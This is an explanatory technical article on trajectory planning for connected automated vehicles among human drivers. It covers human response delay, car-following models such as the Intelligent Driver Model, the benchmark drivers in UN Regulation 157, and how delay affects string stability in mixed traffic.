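# Planning for connected automated vehicles among human drivers: response delay, driving style and game-theoretic models

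## Mixed traffic and what a planner must decide

In mixed traffic, automated vehicles share the road with vehicles that people drive. This will probably last for decades. *Stochastic Time-Optimal Trajectory Planning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Le, Chalaki and colleagues, 2023) cites a forecast that the fleet will not consist entirely of connected automated vehicles until after 2060. Until then, an automated vehicle merging, crossing a junction or following another car needs to estimate what the people around it will do, including how they will respond to its own moves. The planner is the software that turns these estimates into a path and a speed.

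### Automated, connected, or both

An automated vehicle steers, accelerates and brakes under computer control. A connected vehicle exchanges data by radio with other vehicles or with roadside equipment. A vehicle can have either property without the other. Walford (2026) reported in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* that Tesla opened a commercial robotaxi service in Miami in July 2026, and a robotaxi can drive itself using its own sensors, without messages from the cars around it. In the Car2X system described in Volkswagen's *A milestone for greater road safety*, cars send each other hazard warnings by radio and show them on the dashboard, but a person drives.

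A connected automated vehicle (CAV) drives itself and has a radio link. A human-driven vehicle (HDV) has a person at the wheel and, unless stated otherwise, no radio link.

Cameras and radar are limited to line of sight, as ITS America (2023) points out, so a car that has them can still benefit from a radio. A lorry or an embankment can hide a car on the main road from a car on the slip road. A radio on board the vehicle (an on-board unit) or beside the road (a roadside unit) can pass on the hidden car's position and speed. The message describes only what the car is doing now, so the planner must still guess what its driver will do next.

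### How much of the traffic is connected

Most connected cars in late 2026 have human drivers. In April, Traffic Technology Today reported a count by Toyota engineer Juan Alamo of 2.5 million vehicles with the radios and around 3,000 roadside units in Europe. Volkswagen seems to have built most of those vehicles, since eeNews Europe's *Car2X vehicle-to-everything technology aims to reduce crashes in Europe* puts its European production of Car2X models at about 2.3 million.

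China has more roadside equipment, with over 11,000 units by early 2026, according to *未来车辆将被强制安装C-V2X* (范, 2026), a report on whether the country will make vehicle radios compulsory. Chinese carmakers delivered 344,000 passenger cars with factory-fitted C-V2X (cellular vehicle-to-everything, a radio standard for such messages) in the first half of the year, or 4.03% of the market. Li Keqiang, a Tsinghua University engineer whom 范 quotes, expects the country's vehicle-to-road services to reach cars first as apps and dashboard displays, and to connect to automated-driving systems only in 2027.

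The United States is replacing its older radio standard, DSRC, with C-V2X. Roadside units that use DSRC must shut down on 14 December 2026 under the FCC's *Wireless Telecommunications Bureau and Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Provide Guidance* (2025), which leaves C-V2X as the only permitted technology. Few units are affected, since the FCC describes two decades of DSRC deployment as "extremely sparse". A federal programme worth 60 million dollars is testing replacements in Arizona, Texas and Utah, and two of the three sites had held their readiness demonstrations by September 2026, according to USDOT's *V2X Accelerator Reaches Critical Milestone*. They mostly demonstrated warnings to human drivers and signal priority for buses and emergency vehicles. The department was offering up to 5 million dollars in total for prototypes that combine connectivity and automation in one car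 (CAVs). India may move faster. Its transport ministry published a draft rule in August 2026 that would require radios on new vehicles, from two-wheelers to lorries, starting in October 2028, according to IANS's *Centre proposes smart safety system for vehicles to prevent collisions* (2026).

The penetration rate is the share of vehicles on the road that are CAVs. The figures above are not penetration rates, because they count radios, most of which are in cars that people drive. The true rate must be close to zero almost everywhere. The rate matters because it can change how automated vehicles affect traffic. Le and colleagues cite a finding that automated vehicles that change lanes purely for their own benefit improve overall flow only while they make up less than half of the traffic.

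A planner built for the roads of 2026 therefore has to treat nearly every nearby vehicle as one that sends it no data. Research papers often assume that more information is available. The merging system that Le and colleagues propose relies on a coordinator that knows the position of every vehicle near the junction, including HDVs. That would require roadside sensors, or something equivalent, at each junction where the system operates.

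### The planning cycle

A planner takes in the positions and speeds that the sensors measure, forecasts where other road users will be over the next few seconds, and chooses a trajectory (a path with a speed at every point). It sends the first part of that trajectory to the steering, motor and brakes, then starts again with new measurements.

Lin and Tian (2025), in *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving*, list several ways for a planner to choose what the vehicle does: methods that treat obstacles as repelling forces, methods that generate many candidate trajectories and keep the best, hand-written rules, and neural networks. Planners for mixed traffic often use model predictive control. Suppose the planner looks 10 seconds ahead and runs ten times a second. In each run, it searches for the sequence of accelerations over those 10 seconds that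 scores best on a weighted mix of journey time, comfort and energy, subject to hard limits such as a minimum distance to other cars. The vehicle carries out only the first tenth of a second of that plan, then the planner discards the rest and solves the problem again.

Constant replanning limits the effect of small forecasting errors, because each run starts from the other cars' actual positions. It helps less when the forecast is wrong in the same direction every time. If the forecast never allows for a driver making room, the planner will keep finding no room, and the car may reach the end of the slip road without merging.

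### A merge

A connected automated vehicle (CAV) is on a slip road at 20 m/s (72 km/h). A human-driven vehicle (HDV) is approaching in the main lane at 25 m/s (90 km/h), with no other traffic nearby. The CAV's rear bumper is 200 m from the merging point and the HDV's front bumper is 250 m from it, so both are 10 seconds away. If neither changes speed, the HDV will hit the back of the CAV just as it joins the lane, so the CAV has to merge either ahead of the HDV or behind it.

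The CAV can merge ahead of the HDV by accelerating steadily at a gentle 0.56 m/s², reaching the merging point after 8.9 s at 25 m/s. The HDV is then 27.8 m behind if its driver has held a constant speed. To merge behind the HDV with a similar margin, the CAV must slow down steadily and enter at about 14.5 m/s, which is far below the lane's speed, and about 2.6 s later than if it merged ahead.

Going ahead looks better, but the result depends at least as much on the human driver as on the CAV. If the driver accelerates at just 0.5 m/s² over those 8.9 seconds, the gap shrinks from 27.8 m to 8 m, and if the driver decelerates at the same rate, it grows to 47.5 m.

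Four quantities describe how such an encounter went. The first two concern safety.

- **Time to collision** is the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which it is closing. In the merge it starts at 10 s (a 50 m difference in distance to the merging point, closing at 5 m/s). It has a blind spot: when both cars travel at the same speed no collision is in prospect, and the measure is infinite whether they are 50 m apart or 5.
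- **Post-encroachment time** is the interval between one vehicle leaving a conflict area and the next one entering it. Taking the merging point as the conflict area, it is 1.1 s if the CAV goes ahead and the human driver holds speed. It needs no assumption about what either car would have done next, but nobody can measure it until the encounter is over.
- **Travel-time loss** is the extra journey time that traffic causes. Going behind costs the CAV the 2.6 s above, plus the time it needs to get back up to 25 m/s. Going ahead may cost the human driver something instead, if they have to brake.
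- **Penetration rate** describes the traffic and not the single encounter, and studies report the other three against it.

Planners set limits on similar quantities. For example, Le and colleagues require a CAV and a vehicle from the other road to pass the merging point at least a set time apart.

### Three ways to represent the human driver

The simplest representation treats the HDV as a moving obstacle and forecasts that it will continue at 25 m/s whatever the CAV does. This forecast takes little computation and is often good enough over a second or two, but it is unreliable over nine seconds, as the 8 m and 47.5 m outcomes show. Many planners add a margin for uncertainty by treating the driver's behaviour as a random disturbance around the forecast. But a margin wide enough to cover an acceleration of 0.5 m/s² leaves only 8 m to merge into, and a cautious planner will not attempt that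 merge. Le and colleagues warn that methods which leave out human behaviour and its interaction with the automated vehicle tend to produce conservative driving.

The second representation is a driver who follows a rule, usually a car-following model, which calculates the driver's acceleration or speed from the motion of the vehicle in front. The forecast then depends on the CAV's plan, because a CAV that enters the lane becomes the vehicle in front. Le and colleagues use a car-following model by Gordon Newell, in which each driver repeats the movements of the car ahead after a time shift. Their system estimates each driver's time shift as the driver approaches.

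People have their own aims and react to what they think another driver is about to do, whereas a rule reacts only to where the cars are. The third representation therefore treats the human driver as an agent who responds to the planner's choice. For example, a driver who sees the CAV speeding up on the slip road infers what it is trying to do and decides whether to let it in. Lin and Tian describe the on-ramp merge this way, as an encounter with one nearby HDV that may or may not yield. The planner can then use game theory or models trained on driving data to estimate how its own acceleration would change the driver's decision. Both methods require much more information about the driver than a rule does.

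### The Intelligent Driver Model

The most common car-following rule in this field is the Intelligent Driver Model. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing used it in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations* to reproduce traffic jams on German motorways. It gives a driver's acceleration as a function of the driver's own speed $v$, the bumper-to-bumper gap $s$ to the vehicle in front, and the closing speed $\Delta v$, which is positive when the gap is shrinking.

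$$\frac{dv}{dt} = a - a\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{\delta} - a\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2$$

$$s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

The quantity $s^*$ is the gap the driver would like to have at that moment. The other symbols are parameters that describe the driver.

| Symbol | Meaning | Typical value |
|---|---|---|
| $v_0$ | Desired speed on an empty road | 120 km/h |
| $T$ | Time gap the driver keeps when following | 1.6 s |
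| $s_0$ | Gap the driver leaves in standing traffic | 2 m |
| $a$ | Maximum acceleration in everyday driving | 0.73 m/s² |
| $b$ | Comfortable braking | 1.67 m/s² |
| $\delta$ | How abruptly acceleration fades near the desired speed | 4 |

The first two terms on the right-hand side describe driving on an empty road. The driver accelerates at $a$ from rest, then less strongly as $v$ approaches $v_0$. The last term represents braking. It is small when the actual gap is much larger than $s^*$, and it grows with the square of the ratio of $s^*$ to the actual gap as the gap closes.

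The term in $s^*$ that contains $\Delta v$ makes the braking anticipatory. A driver approaching a stationary obstacle at speed $v$ and distance $s$ needs a constant deceleration of at least $v^2/2s$ to stop in time. Ignoring the two smaller terms in $s^*$, the model's deceleration equals this minimum multiplied by the ratio of the minimum to the comfortable deceleration $b$. At 25 m/s and 250 m from the obstacle, the minimum is 1.25 m/s² and the modelled driver brakes at only 0.94 m/s², since there is still time. At the same speed and 100 m, the minimum is 3.1 m/s² and the driver brakes at 5.9 m/s², harder than necessary, to regain control. In both cases the deceleration then moves towards $b$.

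Applied to the merge, the model can predict how hard the human driver will brake, which the fixed one cannot. The driver has an empty lane and holds 25 m/s, so $v_0$ is 25 m/s here and the first two terms cancel. If the CAV enters 27.8 m ahead at the same speed, $s^*$ is 42 m and the driver brakes at 1.67 m/s², which is tolerable because it matches the comfortable value.

If the CAV enters at the same distance but is still travelling at 20 m/s, the desired gap rises to 99 m and the modelled braking to 9.2 m/s², about as hard as a car can brake on dry asphalt. Few real drivers would brake that hard, since 0.45 m/s² is enough to remove the 5 m/s speed difference before the 27.8 m gap closes. The formula was designed for a single lane, where gaps change gradually, and not for a car that appears in the middle of the gap. In its basic form it also excludes the CAV until the CAV is in the lane,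 so a planner that uses it for merging has to treat the car on the slip road as if it were already in front.

The standard model also leaves out response delay, a simplification that matters more for what follows. The driver's acceleration depends on the gap and speeds at that same instant. Some older car-following models did include a delay, and Treiber, Kesting and Helbing later restored it in *Delays, Inaccuracies and Anticipation in Microscopic Traffic Models* by calculating acceleration from the gap and speeds a moment earlier. They warn against confusing this delay with the time gap $T$, which a driver chooses as part of their driving style, whereas the delay is mostly physiological. Without the delay, the model resembles a machine more than a person. *Jam-avoiding adaptive cruise control (ACC) and its impact on traffic dynamics* notes that car-following models of this type may describe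 adaptive cruise control, which holds a set distance automatically, better than they describe the human drivers they were meant for. In the merge, the modelled driver starts to brake the moment the CAV crosses into the lane. A real driver starts later, and if the CAV is still 5 m/s slower, each second of delay takes another 5 m off the gap.

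## What a human response delay is and how long it lasts

Response delay is the time between when a situation calls for a response and when the driver begins one. For example, a driver who has to brake for a car that has just moved into the lane must first notice it, decide to act and start to move. At 25 m/s, a car covers 12.5 m during a delay of 0.5 s, 25 m during 1.0 s and 37.5 m during 1.5 s. If a planner assumes a delay of 0.5 s and the driver takes 1.5 s, the car at that speed starts to slow down 25 m later than predicted.

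### What counts as response delay

Engineers use the word "delay" for several things that happen one after another, or in different machines.

| Quantity | Starts when | Ends when |
|---|---|---|
| Response delay | The situation calls for a response | The driver begins to respond |
| Movement time | The foot leaves the accelerator | The foot reaches the brake pedal |
| Actuation lag | The driver or computer gives a command | The vehicle has carried it out |
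| Communication latency | A vehicle or roadside unit sends a message | Another vehicle receives it |

Time gap and travel-time loss also come in seconds, but neither describes a response, even though many traffic papers call travel-time loss "delay".

Response delay consists of perceiving a change, deciding what to do about it and starting to move. An observer cannot see where one stage ends and the next begins, but a simulation can separate them. In *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026) simulated a driver following another car at 15 m/s, with a time gap of 1.5 s, when the car in front braked hard. The simulated driver's response delay was 1.2 s, with 0.6 s spent perceiving the braking and 0.6 s gathering enough evidence to abandon the current plan. Moving from one pedal to the other added 0.2 s of movement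 time, so the car began to slow after 1.4 s. In another run, at 25 m/s and a time gap of 1 s, perceiving the braking took only about 0.2 s. These durations were simulated rather than measured in people, although the model's total response times follow the trend found in experiments with people.

Measurements of real drivers usually combine the stages. Recordings of ordinary driving often lack reliable pedal data, so researchers measure until the car begins to slow down. Their figures therefore include movement time and any brake lag, which makes them somewhat longer than the response delay alone. Most of the measured "response times" below are of this kind.

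### Measured values

In an influential 2000 paper, Green estimated that drivers take 0.7 to 0.75 s to respond to an event they expect, 1.25 s to respond to an unexpected but common signal such as brake lights, and 1.5 s to respond to a surprising intrusion into their path. Many engineers still want one figure for each level of expectation, because they can put it straight into a simulation.

Engström, Liu and colleagues at Waymo, the American robotaxi company, argue in *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts* (2022; journal version 2024) that response time depends too much on the situation for such a list to work. They cite a meta-analysis of experiments in which a car in front brakes. Average response times ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 s across the experiments, and the time gap between the cars when braking began accounted for 88% of the variation in those averages.

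They also compared four driving-simulator experiments in which the vehicle ahead braked without warning. The figures cover only each driver's first encounter with the braking, when it was still a surprise.

| Drivers | Their vehicle | Time gap when braking began | Deceleration of the vehicle ahead | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Car | 1.3 s | 5.9 m/s² | 1.04 s |
| 48 | Lorry | 1.5 s | 3.4 m/s² | 1.82 s |
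| 20 | Car | 1.5 s | 5.0 m/s² | 2.18 s |
| 8 | Car | 2.5 s | 5.4 m/s² | 3.16 s |

The ten drivers who responded fastest faced the most urgent situation, since the vehicle ahead was already 32 km/h slower than theirs when it braked. The eight slowest had almost twice the time gap and took three times as long to respond. The samples are small, and these figures are averages, which don't show the differences between individual drivers.

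Drivers in a simulator soon stop being surprised by conflicts like those they have already met. In a Canadian experiment with 52 drivers, response times and collision rates changed after the first such conflict, so Schumann and colleagues compared their model only with results from each driver's first encounter.

The longest times come from conflicts with oncoming traffic. In the simulator experiment in *Looking for an out* (Johnson, Engström and colleagues, 2025), an oncoming car suddenly steered into the participant's lane at a steep, medium or shallow angle, with 21 or 22 drivers tested at each angle. Response times ranged from 3.5 to 4.5 s, counted from when the other car began to turn. The drivers probably saw the car promptly, but they could not tell whether it would continue across the road or return to its own lane, and swerving the wrong way could have caused the crash. *Benchmarking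 Driver Responses in Head-On Conflicts* (2026) describes this pattern as stimulus, wait, response, and warns against applying general reaction times to it.

A driver on a motorway may wait in the same way when a car on the slip road speeds up. If so, a planner cannot treat a lack of reaction in the first second or two as a refusal to make room.

### When to start the clock

All of these figures depend on when timing starts. In a laboratory, the experimenter chooses the moment, for example by switching on a brake light and telling people to respond to it. In ordinary traffic, there is often no clear moment to choose. A driver approaching a red light expects the car in front to brake and may already be slowing down, so it makes little sense to time the response from that car's brake lights. A driver on a main road may watch a car approach along a side road for several seconds, and for most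 of that time it looks like any other car that is about to give way. It becomes dangerous by failing to slow down, which does not happen at any particular instant.

Engström and colleagues measure the delay from the first surprising evidence, which is the first observation that conflicts with what the driver expected. They also mark a later point at which the evidence has become conclusive, and call the interval between the two the ramp-up time. When a car ahead brakes, the interval starts with the first unexpected brake light or visible slowing. It ends when the car's image in the driver's eye is growing at 0.05 radians per second, a growth psychologists call looming. For the car on the side road, the interval starts when the car could no longer stop at the line without braking harder than 3 m/s², and ends when it crosses the line.

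The team applied this method to 36 rear-end crashes and near-crashes from SHRP2, an American study that recorded more than 3,000 volunteers in their daily driving. Response times were skewed, with a long tail of slow ones. A straight line fitted to the data gave, in seconds:

$$t_{\text{response}} = 0.63 + 0.47\,t_{\text{ramp-up}}$$

Suppose the car on the side road approaches at 10 m/s. Braking at 3 m/s², it would need 16.7 m to stop, so the response delay is counted from the moment it is 16.7 m from the line, if it is still travelling at 10 m/s. At that speed it will reach the line 1.67 s later. The formula predicts a response after 1.41 s, about a quarter of a second before the car enters the main road. The formula is based on 36 events that were all rear-end conflicts, so this example goes beyond its evidence, but it shows how the method sets a starting point for the delay when nothing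 in the scene marks one.

Green's figure of 1.25 s for brake lights matches the formula only when the ramp-up time is about 1.3 s. It is too long for conflicts that develop faster and too short for those that develop more slowly. When Engström and colleagues applied the formula to the four simulator experiments above, it explained 62% of the variance in the averages.

It does much less well for single events. The correlation between ramp-up time and response time was 0.55, so ramp-up time explains only about 30% of the variation in response time between events. The sample also left out drivers who were looking away, a drowsy driver, and five events in which the driver never responded. This suits the team's aim of describing an attentive, unimpaired driver as a benchmark for automated vehicles, but a planner on the road also has to deal with distracted drivers.

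The timing also relied on human judgement. Two people marked the start and end points on video, and settled disagreements of 0.3 s or more by discussion. Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström (2023), in *Measuring Surprise in the Wild*, tried to automate this step with a neural network trained on real traffic to predict where other road users will be. One of their measures compares where a car is now with the prediction the network made a second or two earlier:

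$$S = -\log P(x)$$

Here $P(x)$ is the probability that the earlier prediction assigned to what then happened. With natural logarithms, an outcome given a 50% chance scores 0.7 and one given a 1% chance scores 4.6. The team tried this and three related measures on two recorded events, a sudden cut-in and a car that braked abruptly during a right turn.

Automating the measurement still leaves some arbitrary choices. For one of the team's new measures, comparing the scene with an older prediction made the surprise signal start to rise earlier. So the choice of how old a prediction to use affects when the response delay is taken to begin, and therefore its measured length.

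### Evidence accumulation

A model with a fixed delay waits a set time after the clock starts and then brakes, whatever happens in between. In an evidence accumulation model, the driver gathers evidence that a response is needed, and acts once there is enough of it. The usual equation is:

$$dD = v\,dt + \sigma\,dW$$

$D$ is the evidence gathered so far. The drift $v$, which is not a speed here, is the average rate at which evidence comes in. The term $\sigma\,dW$ adds random noise, so the response time varies even for the same driver in the same situation. The driver acts when $D$ reaches a boundary. A higher boundary makes the driver respond later but makes them less likely to brake unnecessarily. The model also adds a non-decision time for everything outside the weighing of evidence, such as processing the image and moving the foot.

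With one boundary, the model predicts when a driver brakes. With two boundaries, one for each option, it also predicts a choice, such as whether a driver turning left goes through a gap in oncoming traffic or waits for the next one.

The merge from the previous section shows why the delay depends on the situation. The slower CAV enters the lane 27.8 m ahead of the human driver. If the drift equals looming and there is no noise, the accumulated evidence is the total growth of the CAV's image, so the driver responds once the image has grown by a fixed amount. A car 1.8 m wide fills an angle of about 1.8/27.8, or 0.0647 radians, at that distance. If the boundary is a growth of 0.0142 radians, the evidence reaches it when the gap has shrunk to 22.8 m. The boundary and the non-decision time of 0.4 s are illustrative values.

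| | CAV 5 m/s slower | CAV 10 m/s slower |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach the boundary | 1.0 s | 0.5 s |
| Non-decision time | 0.4 s | 0.4 s |
| Braking starts after | 1.4 s | 0.9 s |
| Gap lost by then | 7 m | 9 m |

When the gap closes twice as fast, the driver responds half a second sooner, but the gap still shrinks more before the response. A planner that applied the 1.4 s delay from the slower case to the faster one would predict that the gap shrinks by 14 m instead of 9 m.

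*Knowing When to Move* (Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 publications that apply such models to drivers and pedestrians. Seven of them compared accumulation with a fixed threshold, where the driver responds as soon as a cue such as looming passes a set value. Five favoured accumulation, one found a partial improvement and one favoured the threshold. The five are not independent, because two analysed the same data and the other three share an author.

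Accumulation models have had mixed results against other kinds of model. In one study, a statistical regression predicted the timing of braking better than an accumulation model did. In another, an accumulation model reproduced pedestrians' crossing decisions about as well as a neural network, but matched the data in fewer conditions than a threshold model did. Some researchers find that the boundary should fall as time runs out, so that a driver needs less evidence when the situation is urgent, while others fit the data equally well with a constant boundary.

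The review lists further weaknesses. Only 10 of the 28 publications tested an accumulation model on data not used to fit it. Fourteen fitted a single set of parameters to all participants, which may not describe any one of them. This is a problem for a planner that has to respond to individual drivers. The starting point is again a difficulty, because the conclusions can depend on when the decision is assumed to have begun. Of the 28 publications, 23 share at least one author with the review, so this is largely a research community assessing its own work.

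The evidence that response delay varies is stronger than the evidence that accumulation explains the variation. Two of the reviewed studies, including the one by Engström and colleagues, found that drivers in real rear-end emergencies responded sooner when the danger built up faster. Accumulation predicts this, but neither study fitted an accumulation model to those drivers, and another model in which urgency shortens the delay might explain the result equally well.

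### The benchmark driver in UN Regulation 157

Regulators also need a figure for human response delay, because they must decide which crashes an automated vehicle should be able to avoid. UN Regulation 157 governs the approval of automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car in its lane on motorways at up to 130 km/h. It requires them to perform at least as well as a "competent and careful" human driver. An annex to the 2023 text contains two mathematical models of such a driver as guidance on which crashes are preventable when another car cuts in, when a car ahead leaves the lane and reveals a slower one, or when the car ahead brakes.

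One of the models has a fixed delay. In a cut-in, the modelled driver does not react until the other car has moved more than 0.375 m from the centre of its own lane. The driver then takes 0.4 s to perceive the risk and 0.75 s to start braking, a total of 1.15 s, in which a car at 25 m/s travels 29 m. After that, the driver brakes if the time to collision is below 2 s. Deceleration takes a further 0.6 s to reach 7.6 m/s², but this is actuation lag and is not included in the delay. The regulation does not explain where these values come from, although a document by the Japanese car manufacturers' association gives some background.

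The other model uses fuzzy logic, which grades danger on a scale from 0 to 1 instead of applying a sharp threshold. The model predicts the paths of both cars and brakes in proportion to the risk, at up to 6 m/s².

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025), in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, tested both models on 38 real cut-ins from SHRP2 that had ended in near-crashes. They reconstructed each event in simulation and replaced the human driver's braking with a model's. With no braking at all, 24 of the 38 simulated events ended in a crash.

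The fixed-delay model braked in 34 events. It braked later than the human driver in 27 of them, by a median of 0.5 s across all 34, and crashed in three. The fuzzy model never crashed, but it braked earlier than the human in 28 of the 38 events, by a median of 0.7 s across all 38. In five events it braked more than 2 s early, and once it braked for a car that was still two lanes away.

The delay of 1.15 s only partly explains the late braking. Olleja and colleagues also point to the trigger, which depends on how far the other car has moved sideways and not on how fast it is moving. A faster car therefore travels farther sideways during the delay. For example, a car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has its side 0.85 m from the line. If it drifts across at 0.5 m/s, the fixed-delay model brakes when the car is 0.1 m over the line. If it swerves at 1.5 m/s, it is already 1.25 m over when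 the model brakes. All three of the model's crashes involved a car with a relatively high sideways speed. Most of the human drivers (63%) braked while the other car was still entirely in its own lane, but the fixed-delay model did so in only 35% of the events.

The comparison makes the human drivers look somewhat better than they are. The researchers used near-crashes, in which every driver avoided a collision, and excluded events involving distraction. Drivers who responded later in similar cut-ins may have crashed and so never entered the sample. But the regulation's benchmark is meant to be a competent and careful driver, and it is hard to call a driver competent and careful who crashes where attentive people did not.

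### What a regulator gains and loses with a fixed delay

A fixed delay is easy to publish, check and apply equally to every manufacturer. Anyone can run the fixed-delay model, which needs no video annotators or neural network. Olleja and colleagues ran it with open-source software. If a manufacturer disputes a result, both sides can repeat the calculation.

The regulator loses accuracy in both directions. If the benchmark driver brakes too late, some crashes that a careful person would avoid count as unpreventable, and an automated vehicle can have them and still pass. If the benchmark driver brakes too early, as the fuzzy model tends to, the automated vehicle may have to prevent crashes that no person could. The vehicle may also learn to brake for every small movement in the next lane, which would annoy its passengers and could endanger the cars behind.

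A rule could be more detailed than a single delay but simpler than a full model of the mind. Olleja and colleagues suggest adding a measure of urgency, such as the other car's sideways speed. A rule like the straight line above would need only two published numbers, but it would also need an agreed definition of when to start timing the response, which is harder to write into law than a delay.

In June 2026, Waymo presented Reference Driver (ReD), a benchmark based on the model by Schumann and colleagues (Waymo, 2026). The simulated driver keeps predicting what other road users will do, accumulates surprise when events differ from the prediction, and then chooses whether to brake, swerve or do both, so its response time is not fixed. ReD runs without human annotators, so Waymo can apply it to thousands of scenarios. The company has released the research code for non-commercial use.

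A regulator would have reasons to hesitate before adopting ReD. Waymo uses it to judge its own cars, and four of the seven people who developed the underlying model work there. The developers adjusted the model's parameters by hand to match human behaviour in two types of conflict, although it then largely matched drivers in a third without further adjustment. The model also contains randomness, so the same scenario can end in a crash on one run and not on the next. A rule would therefore have to state how many runs count as a pass.

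A realistic benchmark also reproduces human failures. When the oncoming car in the experiment by Johnson and colleagues turned in at the medium angle, most participants crashed, and the simulated driver crashed in 82% of runs. When Schumann and colleagues let the simulated driver consider ten times as many possible manoeuvres, it crashed in 52% of runs. A regulator using a strictly human benchmark might excuse an automated vehicle for a crash that more computation could have prevented.

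## How response delay affects safe gaps and traffic waves

A late response uses up the gap, and it can also make a driver brake harder than the car ahead did. The next driver may then brake harder still, which is how a brief slowdown turns into a traffic jam. A planner has to allow for both effects, and a car that is good at preventing jams can be bad at keeping a safe gap.

### The gap a delay uses up

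Suppose two cars travel at the same speed $v$ and the one in front brakes to a standstill. The driver behind responds after a delay $\tau$, then brakes too, no harder than the car in front. The driver avoids a collision if the gap at the start was at least

$$s_{\min} = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2b} - \frac{v^2}{2b_L}$$

where $b$ is the deceleration of the car behind and $b_L$ that of the car in front. If both brake equally hard, the last two terms cancel and the driver needs a gap of $v\tau$. In other words, the time gap has to be longer than the response delay.

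In the merge described earlier, the CAV joins the lane 27.8 m ahead of the human driver, a time gap of 1.11 s with both cars at 25 m/s. If the CAV then brakes to a standstill at 7 m/s², a driver who responds after 1.0 s and brakes just as hard stops 2.8 m behind it. A driver who responds after 1.5 s hits it at a closing speed of 10.5 m/s (38 km/h). If the human driver's car can brake at only 6 m/s², the required gap grows by 7.4 m, and even a driver who responds after 1.0 s crashes.

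Drivers respond faster in urgent situations, but perhaps not fast enough. Even in the most urgent of the simulator experiments above, they took 1.04 s on average, so leaving a following driver 1.11 s is enough only if that driver is not much slower than average.

### Settling, damping and avoiding collisions

A car has plant stability if its speed and its gap to the car in front return to steady values after a disturbance. A line of cars has string stability if a disturbance shrinks as it passes back from car to car. Neither property rules out collisions, because both describe how cars recover from small disturbances when they are already travelling at matched speeds, and neither sets a minimum gap. In the equations, a car can pass through the one in front and still settle behind it.

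Delay affects the two kinds of stability at different points, which a simple driver model can show. Chen, Orosz and Molnar (2024), in *Safe and Stable Connected Cruise Control for Connected Automated Vehicles*, describe human drivers with an equation that, below the speed limit, reads:

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = \alpha\left[\kappa h(t-\tau) - v(t-\tau)\right] + \beta\left[v_L(t-\tau) - v(t-\tau)\right]$$

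Here $v$ is the driver's speed, $v_L$ is the leader's speed, and $h$ is the gap to the leader minus the distance the driver leaves in standing traffic. The driver considers $\kappa h$ the right speed for the gap, and adjusts towards it with strength $\alpha$ and towards the leader's speed with strength $\beta$. All the information on the right-hand side is $\tau$ seconds old. Chen and colleagues include the car's own powertrain delay in $\tau$, so it is slightly longer than the response delay alone.

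Now let the leader's speed rise and fall slightly around a steady value, once every $2\pi/\omega$ seconds. The follower's speed will swing at the same frequency but with a different size. Since the gap changes at the rate $v_L - v$, the equation gives the ratio of the follower's swing to the leader's:

$$G(i\omega) = \frac{\alpha\kappa + i\omega\beta}{\alpha\kappa + i\omega(\alpha+\beta) - \omega^2 e^{i\omega\tau}}$$

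The imaginary unit $i$ keeps track of timing, and the size of the ratio is $|G|$. A disturbance does not grow if $|G|$ is at most 1, which means that the numerator is no larger than the denominator. Squaring the size of each, subtracting and dividing by $\omega^2$ turns this into a condition that must hold at every frequency:

$$\omega^2 + \alpha^2 + 2\alpha\beta - 2\alpha\kappa\cos(\omega\tau) - 2(\alpha+\beta)\,\omega\sin(\omega\tau) \ge 0$$

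Without delay, the sine term vanishes and the condition reduces to $\alpha + 2\beta \ge 2\kappa$. A driver meets it by responding strongly enough to the leader's speed compared with the gap. With a delay, the sine term usually contributes most to instability. It grows with $\alpha + \beta$, so delay turns strong corrections from helpful to harmful.

A driver with $\alpha = 0.2$, $\beta = 0.7$ and $\kappa = 0.6$ per second keeps a time gap of 1.67 s plus the standstill distance.

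| Response delay | Left side of the condition at $\omega = 0.5$ | Does one car settle? | Do disturbances shrink at every frequency? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.33 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.4 s | 0.16 | Yes | Yes |
| 1.0 s | −0.07 | Yes | No |

String stability fails once the delay exceeds about 0.68 s. A single car behind a steady leader still settles until the delay reaches about 1.57 s, after which its swings grow. Green's estimates of human response delay, from 0.7 to 1.5 s, all lie between these limits. A driver with a delay in this range would follow one car without obvious difficulty, but a long line of such drivers would produce waves.

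With a delay of 1.0 s, disturbances that repeat every 4 to 18 s grow, while slower and faster ones shrink. At $\omega = 0.5$, or one cycle every 12.6 s, each car enlarges the disturbance by 7%, so it doubles after about ten cars. Disturbances that repeat every 5.5 s grow the most, by almost 80% per car.

Real traffic is more stable than the model predicts, partly for reasons the model leaves out. Its drivers look only at the car directly ahead. Treiber, Kesting and Helbing found in simulations that drivers who watch several cars ahead and anticipate what comes next can largely make up for their delay. The calculation also applies only to small disturbances. Once a wave is strong enough to bring cars to a halt, their speed cannot drop any further.

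### How many drivers one CAV can steady

A CAV can break up a wave by passing on a smaller disturbance than it receives. The ratios of outgoing to incoming disturbance multiply along the line of vehicles, so a large enough reduction by the CAV can offset the growth caused by several human drivers behind it. Suppose the CAV halves every disturbance and each driver has the 1.0 s delay from the example. The CAV then offsets nine drivers if the swings come every 12.6 s, but only one if they come every 5.5 s. Across all frequencies, a CAV can steady only as many drivers as it offsets at the worst frequency, so the number depends heavily on how the drivers respond at that frequency.

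Li, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging vehicle connectivity and autonomy to stabilize flow in mixed traffic conditions*, calculated how many HDVs one CAV can steady when drivers respond late and differ from one another. They cite earlier work by Wu and others, which assumed identical drivers with no delay and concluded that CAVs spread evenly through traffic can remove waves at a penetration rate of 6%, or about one CAV for every 16 HDVs. Li and colleagues tuned a CAV's controller to steady as many drivers as possible, and found that it could steady fewer once they added delay and differences between drivers. They plot the number against the frequency of the disturbance and do not give a single figure for the drop.

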